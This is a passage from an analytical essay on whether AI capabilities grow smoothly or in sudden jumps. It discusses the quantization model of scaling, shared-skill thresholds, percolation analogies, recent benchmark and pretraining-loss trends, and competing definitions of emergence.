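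To look for individual skills, which it calls quanta, "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" grouped 10,000 tokens that its smallest model predicted well. It put tokens in the same group if training on them would change the model's parameters in similar ways. Many groups had a recognisable theme, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. If the groups are quanta, their sizes should fall with rank as a power law with exponent −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The measurement agrees with the prediction, but it is also consistent with any exponent from −1.44 to −1.04, so many other theories would have passed the same test.

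*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) found that the frequencies of board positions follow a power law when the program AlphaZero plays Connect Four and Pentago. This supports the theory's assumption about frequencies in a domain other than language, but it doesn't support the claim that networks learn in discrete pieces. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the theory with the claim that repeated passes over the same text don't supply new rare skills. Parameters and unique data therefore jointly limit how many quanta a model can learn, and adding more of one helps little when the other is scarce.

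Liu and colleagues compare the theory with their domino model, in which a network learns skills one after another instead of in parallel. In both models, the loss falls smoothly as a power law during training, but at different rates. With α = 0.083, the exponent is 0.077 if skills are learned in parallel and 0.083 if they are learned one after another, which would be hard to tell apart in practice. Liu and colleagues think published scaling laws fit the domino model somewhat better, but they don't claim that it fully describes scaling. Both models also predict no improvement if skill frequencies follow Zipf's law exactly, which contradicts observation.

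Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) report the most detailed recent test in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. They trained a network on 64 parity tasks of unequal frequency. The loss on each task dropped sharply at its own time, and the drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the drop for a typical task. The network generally learned more frequent tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time of learning.

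Minniti and colleagues also dropped the assumption that skills are independent, and considered a hierarchy in which a few basic skills support a growing number of specialised ones. If the number of skills grows with depth while the demand for each falls at a matching rate, the total loss is again a power law. In artificial tasks built to have this structure, the measured exponents for network width were within 6% of the prediction. For data, the errors ranged from 10% to 27%, and the fits used only the middle part of each curve. The experiments confirm that a hierarchy of skills can produce smooth progress, but they can't show that natural text has such a hierarchy. Minniti and colleagues have not yet tested the theory on large language models.

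Even if the theory is right about the loss, it doesn't settle how smoothly the effects of AI will grow, because the loss weights each skill by how often it helps to predict text. The ability to find flaws in widely used software may rarely help with that and still matter a great deal. A 0.0045% drop in the loss could come from learning the plot of an obscure novel or from learning something that changes an industry.

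### Abilities that wait for the same skill

The sum of many jumps is smooth only if the jumps happen at different times. Many abilities could arrive together if they all depend on one skill that a model learns late.

Minniti and colleagues built a small example with 32 tasks, each combining a private parity with one shared by all the tasks. In the task they highlight, the network learned the private parity first. The loss then stayed at half a bit until the network learned the shared parity, and then fell sharply. When the network learns the shared parity, it can simultaneously complete every task whose private parity it has already learned.

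Large language models could behave in the same way, but there is reason to expect them to learn widely shared skills early. In Minniti and colleagues' approximation, the time a network takes to learn a skill is proportional to κ/p, where p is the share of examples that require the skill and κ is how hard it is to learn given what the network already knows. A skill required by 20% of examples will therefore take as long to learn as one required by 0.002% only if it is 10,000 times as hard. Induction heads fit this pattern, since they help with a lot of text and form early in training. Many abilities can arrive late and together only if they depend on a widely needed skill that is extremely hard to learn.

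A network can also learn a task without first learning its usual prerequisites. Minniti and colleagues trained networks on basic tasks and on tasks that combined them. When the combined tasks appeared about as often as the basic ones, the networks learned the basic tasks first. When the combined tasks appeared five times as often, the networks learned most of them before the basic ones, apparently by a direct route. Whether one task depends on another can therefore vary with the training data.

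Abilities can also arrive together when tasks need many skills at once. According to Michaud and colleagues, performance on a task should improve sharply if the task depends on one quantum or on several that are close together in the order of learning, and gradually if they are far apart.

Suppose that every job requires 100 skills drawn at random from a list of a million, and that a model learns the list in order. A model that has learned a share x of the list can do a share x^100 of the jobs, which is 5% when x is 97.0% and 95% when x is 99.95%. If the number of skills is proportional to the number of parameters, making the model 3% larger raises the share of jobs it can do from 5% to 95%. With only two skills per job, the model would have to be more than four times as large for the same gain. The loss barely changes in either case, so a smooth scaling law would not show that the gain was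 coming.

This is a strong reply to anyone who infers smooth effects from a smooth loss. But the jump is so steep because every job draws on the same list. If half the jobs needed only the first 100,000 skills, there would be two jumps, and the second would require a model ten times as large as the first. If there were many classes of jobs, each needing the skills up to a different point on the list, the total would rise gradually again. People can also supply the skills a model lacks. AI Impacts gives the example of navigation, where computers helped human drivers long before cars could drive themselves. It adds that this doesn't work for every strength, since a driver can't use the speed of a computer that can't drive safely.

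### The record to December 2026

Broad measures of AI ability have mostly risen smoothly. The evaluation group METR tracks the length of the tasks AI can complete, and *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that this length has grown roughly exponentially for several years. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

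Two months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The new score was above the earlier trend, but five points is about four months of progress at the earlier rate. By AI Impacts' measure that is a very small discontinuity, since the group treats ten years as large. Within about a week, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record.

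Pretraining has changed much more. OpenAI published a record of its base models' loss, a measure of their error in predicting text, on unseen code from the company. METR used this record to calculate, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

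A sevenfold increase in speed is a change of slope rather than a jump, just as a car's position changes continuously while it speeds up from 10 to 70 kilometres an hour. Random graphs can produce a similar bend. Just above the threshold, the giant component's share of the nodes grows by about two percentage points for each 1% increase in the number of edges. The acceleration therefore has roughly the shape that percolation would predict, and the absence of a jump isn't evidence against a percolation explanation.

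But percolation predicts a bend in the share plotted against the number of links, not against the date. A curve plotted against time also bends when developers start to spend more or work differently. Spending alone is unlikely to explain this bend. Suppose that effective computation, which counts better methods as extra computation, had been growing tenfold a year. For excess loss to fall seven times as fast under an unchanged scaling law, effective computation would have to grow about ten-million-fold a year. Something besides more of the same inputs must have contributed. It could be a phase transition, but it could also be a new training method or training data that more closely resemble OpenAI's code.

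There is good evidence that methods have changed a great deal. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable models of their time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. A plot of capability against those estimates would have had its points in the wrong places, and could have shown a false bend or hidden a real one.

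Better algorithms could also cause a huge jump in performance at a fixed scale, by carrying a model across a threshold. Suppose the peeling process has an average of five skills per text and one training text per skill. That is too little data to set off the cascade in the simplest learner, whose test error is 99%. A learner that can cope with two unknown skills in a text is already past its own threshold, so it learns nearly everything from the same data. Its test error is about 3%, if we still require it to know every skill in a text.

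The recent record is therefore compatible with a random-graph threshold but is not evidence for one. To provide evidence, a developer would have to hold the method and the mixture of data fixed, train models at many scales with several seeds each, and show both that the bend stays at the same scale and that it gets sharper in larger systems. Companies change their methods from one model to the next to improve them, so their published results almost never meet these conditions.

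### Proofs and other all-or-nothing results

Some achievements are sudden by nature. For example, a proof of a conjecture is either complete or not, and the first complete proof has a definite date.

Suppose that a proof takes 200 steps, that a model gets each step right with the same probability, and that a checker rejects any proof with an error. At 95% per step, a single attempt has a 0.0035% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is about 3%. At 97% per step, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is about 90%. A modest improvement, which could have happened gradually over months, turns a problem that the model would probably fail to solve into one that it will probably solve.

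The number of problems a model solves from a long list chosen in advance is a better measure of its progress in mathematics than a single result, which can make it look as if the model suddenly learned advanced mathematics. If the problems vary widely in length and difficulty, that number will rise gradually as the model improves, even though each solution is all or nothing. A gradual rise in ability can still have sudden consequences. If a model breaks a widely used code, for example, the date it does so matters more to the people affected than how gradually its ability rose.

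### What complexity scientists mean by emergence

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell call a change emergent only if there is a new, simpler description of the system that predicts its behaviour without tracking the details underneath. Fluid dynamics, for example, describes water through quantities such as pressure rather than the motion of each molecule. By this standard, a sudden jump in ability is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence.

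They list five conditions and expect an emergent system to meet at least some of them:

- Adding more components leads to a new internal organisation.
- The system goes through a rapid change, such as a phase transition, into a state that calls for a new description.
- The system uses compressed representations of its own.
- The system discovers a new set of basic elements with which to encode regularities.
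- Abilities gained on one task carry over to different tasks.

Their example of a jump without emergence is a computer program that works only once its last piece is in place. Performance jumps when the programmer adds that piece, but the program has not reorganised itself. If a model gains an ability in the same way, by acquiring the last skill it needs, they would not call the ability emergent, however abruptly it appears.

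They also question the comparison with physical phase transitions. Temperature is a single number, whereas the "scale" of a language model refers to billions of interdependent parameters, a vast body of text whose words depend on one another, or both. The objection also applies to threshold theorems, which describe what happens as one probability p rises. Two training runs of the same scale but with different data may have quite different values of p, if a single p describes them at all.

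Krakauer and colleagues find some cases promising. They cite unpublished work by Guth and Ménard in which, as image networks grew, a peak in their error coincided with a change in the statistical pattern of their weights. They also cite a study of a language model in which a drop in loss coincided with the appearance of internal structure that tracks syntax. Both cases pair a change in performance with a change inside the network. Krakauer and colleagues think claims about larger models lack this kind of evidence.

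Scientists define emergence in different ways. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review that covers physics, biology and social science, defines an emergent property as one that the whole has and its parts lack. It lists discontinuity and unpredictability among the features that people often associate with emergence, and notes that nobody has established whether either is necessary or sufficient. By this looser definition, a model's ability to translate would be emergent even if it improved gradually from the start.

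A jump that fails Krakauer and colleagues' test could be just as disruptive as one that passes, so the label matters less for forecasting sudden progress than the evidence behind it. Evidence of a change in internal organisation would at least suggest what is causing the jump, and so what to measure in the next model.

### Has anyone predicted a threshold in advance?

Researchers have predicted transitions in small systems whose structure they knew. Huberman and Hogg made their prediction before an experiment confirmed it. Lubana and colleagues correctly predicted how a transition would move as they enlarged an artificial language, though not the training step at which it would occur.

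Michaud and colleagues suggest estimating how often a skill would help a language model predict its training text. If the skill helps with a share p of the training examples, and the model needs τ such examples to learn it, the model should learn it once the training set contains about τ/p examples. Researchers could estimate τ from common skills that models have already learned, then apply it to rarer ones. The method assumes that all skills are equally hard and don't depend on one another. It also requires someone to recognise the skill in a text, which is difficult if no model has shown it yet.

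In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues instead fine-tuned small models on a task and extrapolated from how the results changed with the amount of extra training. On some standard tests, they could predict whether models with up to four times as much training computation would perform above chance. The larger models already existed, so this tested the method on known cases and was not a forecast. A factor of four also gives little warning, because one generation of models can use many times as much computation as the last.

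In a random graph, the growth of clusters gives early warning of a giant component. Below the threshold, the average size of the cluster that contains a given node is 1/(1 − c), where c is the average number of edges per node. When this size reaches 10, c is 0.9, so the graph needs about 11% more edges to reach the threshold. When it reaches 100, the graph needs only about 1% more. Nobody yet knows how to identify clusters of skills inside a language model, but an observer who could measure them could see the threshold coming even while every test that depends on a giant component still showed no progress.
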